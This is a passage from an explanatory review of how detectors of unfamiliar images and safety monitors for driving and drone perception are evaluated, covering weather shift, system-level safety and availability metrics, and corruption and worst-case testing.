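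Fog is harder to correct for because nobody has labelled the new images. If more images than usual get high unfamiliarity scores, the weather may have changed or more unfamiliar objects may have appeared. Balachandran proves that this ambiguity limits any method that resets the threshold without labels.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 images are unfamiliar and all of them score in the range that normally contains the top 10% of familiar images. That range also contains 95 of the 950 familiar images, for a total of 145. But 1,000 familiar images in fog could produce the same scores, so a method that must keep false alarms to 10% even in fog can reject at most 100 images. If the scores don't separate the 145 images, the method will catch at most 100/145, or 69%, of the unfamiliar ones on average. This is a worst case, and real unfamiliar images may be easier to separate.

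Some detectors instead keep learning from the images they receive, as DART does with its running averages. Balachandran tested other such detectors on streams where at most 10% of the inputs were unfamiliar, with the unfamiliar ones arriving in bursts. One type stores examples it considers unfamiliar, but more than 90% of its stored examples were familiar. Its AUROC was on average 16.3 points lower than that of a version that didn't update. DART's main tests used batches in which half the inputs were unfamiliar, so they don't show how it would behave on such a stream.

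*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) illustrates how resetting a threshold can cause false alarms, although the network it tested locates vehicles and pedestrians and is not an unfamiliarity detector. With a confidence threshold chosen so that it missed at most 20% of objects on clear days, the network missed 28% to 36% at night. Lower thresholds brought the miss rate back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image, too many for a car to brake for them all.

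### Measuring the effect on the whole system

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, measure what a detector does for the system it protects. They assign two scores to the consequences of each prediction. The safety return *R<sup>S</sup>* is low if the prediction leads to danger, and the mission return *R<sup>M</sup>* is low if it stops the system from doing its job. Averaging over *n* test images gives three measures:

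$$\text{safety gain} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(R^S_{\text{with}}(x_i) - R^S_{\text{without}}(x_i)\big)$$

$$\text{residual hazard} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(R^S_{\text{perfect}}(x_i) - R^S_{\text{with}}(x_i)\big)$$

$$\text{availability cost} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(R^M_{\text{without}}(x_i) - R^M_{\text{with}}(x_i)\big)$$

"With" and "without" refer to the detector, and "perfect" means a classifier that is always right. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the danger without the detector.

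In the simplest version, the safety return is 0 if the system accepts a wrong label and 1 otherwise. The mission return is 0 if the system rejects a correct label and 1 otherwise. Here is a made-up case with 1,000 images in each kind of weather:

| | Clear weather | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels from the classifier | 50 | 300 |
| Wrong labels rejected | 30 | 240 |
| Correct labels rejected | 45 | 280 |
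| Safety gain | 0.030 | 0.240 |
| Residual hazard | 0.020 | 0.060 |
| Availability cost | 0.045 | 0.280 |

In clear weather, the average safety return is 0.95 without the detector and 0.98 with it. In fog, the detector catches 80% of the errors, compared with 60% in clear weather, but it misses three times as many.

The returns can also reflect how serious each error is. Guerin and colleagues note that mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit is worse than confusing two similar speed limits. Suppose 5 of the 20 errors the detector misses in clear weather involve stop signs, and each of these lowers the return by 1, while every other error lowers it by 0.1. The safety gain is then 0.003 and the residual hazard 0.0065. The detector therefore removes less than a third of the danger, although it still catches 60% of the errors.

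Guerin and colleagues tested their measures in a driving simulator, in which a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. A monitor checked the image contrast and whether detected objects changed implausibly between frames, and it stopped the car if it found a problem. They ran 53 simulations with distortions such as smoke, rain and sun flare, and scored the monitor in two ways.

| What the returns measure | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
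|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and time spent driving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor removes about three quarters of the hazard when judged frame by frame, with little downside. But in simulated driving, it prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80%. Driving time fell so much partly because a car that stopped never started again in that simulation, so one false alarm could keep it stopped for the rest of the run. A car that only slowed down briefly would lose less time.

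False alarms can also reduce safety. In another test, a drone had to find an emergency landing place, and its monitor rejected places that looked dangerous. If the monitor rejected every candidate, the drone opened a parachute wherever it was. The monitor's safety gain was 0.805 when Guerin and colleagues scored it on rejecting bad places, but only 0.108 when they scored it on where the drone finally landed, partly because it had rejected good places when there was no other safe option.

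### What each kind of test can support

Testing on real images is the most direct way to estimate a detector's miss rate, but it takes a lot of images. If a detector catches all of 300 independently sampled unfamiliar images, a tester can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1%. At the rate in the car example, finding 300 unfamiliar images takes about 300,000 images. If 2% of driving happens in fog, finding 300 in fog takes about 15 million, and somebody has to pick out the unfamiliar ones. Corruption tests take much less work and let a tester change one condition at a time.

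An average over corruptions estimates performance for an assumed mix of conditions, so its weights should match how common each condition is in real use. Suppose a detector misses 2% of unfamiliar images in clear weather, 10% in fog and 30% in snow. The unweighted average is 14%, but if 90% of the unfamiliar images appear in clear weather, 8% in fog and 2% in snow, the expected miss rate is 3.2%. Even with the right weights, the estimate can be wrong if synthetic fog and snow affect the detector differently from real fog and snow.

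Averages are easy to compare and, going by the results of Agnihotri and colleagues, may help rank systems. But a single average can hide changes in ranking with severity. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested classifiers at seven levels of contrast change and found that their order changed between levels. An average is also a poor guide to performance in new conditions if the training data already contained the corruptions used in the test. Ferreira and colleagues recommend testing every threat identified as likely in a safety analysis of the particular system, which is a better starting point than a fixed list of 15 corruptions.

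A worst-case test is more useful for finding weaknesses than for predicting failures in use. If one kind of blur makes a detector miss half of all unfamiliar objects, engineers know what to fix, or when to switch to another sensor. But the test doesn't measure how often that blur will occur, so it can't forecast the number of accidents. Passing the test doesn't prove that a detector is safe either, because a badly exposed photograph may differ from all 75 corrupted versions. Still, Agnihotri and colleagues found that a network's score on its worst corruption predicted its real-weather results slightly better than its average score did.

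A combined attack tests how much safety margin a detector has left after corruption, and it can reveal a weakness that separate tests miss, as it did for ATOM on house numbers. Ordinary sensor noise is much less harmful than the attack, so a high miss rate under attack is a reason to investigate the detector but doesn't show how often it will fail on the road.

There is some evidence that resistance to adversarial noise helps with small natural changes. Taori and colleagues tested classifiers on the worst of several neighbouring video frames. Classifiers trained against adversarial noise beat the expected accuracy by an average of 6.7 points on one dataset. But this training also made them less accurate overall, and ResNet-50s trained this way scored 8.5 points lower on those frames than ordinary ResNet-50s. None of these camera, weather or hospital studies tested whether a detector that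 withstands combined attacks also makes fewer mistakes in real use.

Testers can also combine ordinary conditions without an attacker. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) points out that a system's separate limits for fog and rain don't show which mixtures it can handle. It therefore varies weather and lighting together while keeping the road scenes the same. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) tests the detection of unexpected obstacles at several fog levels. Fog affected detection more with one of its two networks than with the other. Separate tests of obstacles without fog and of empty foggy roads could have missed this difference.
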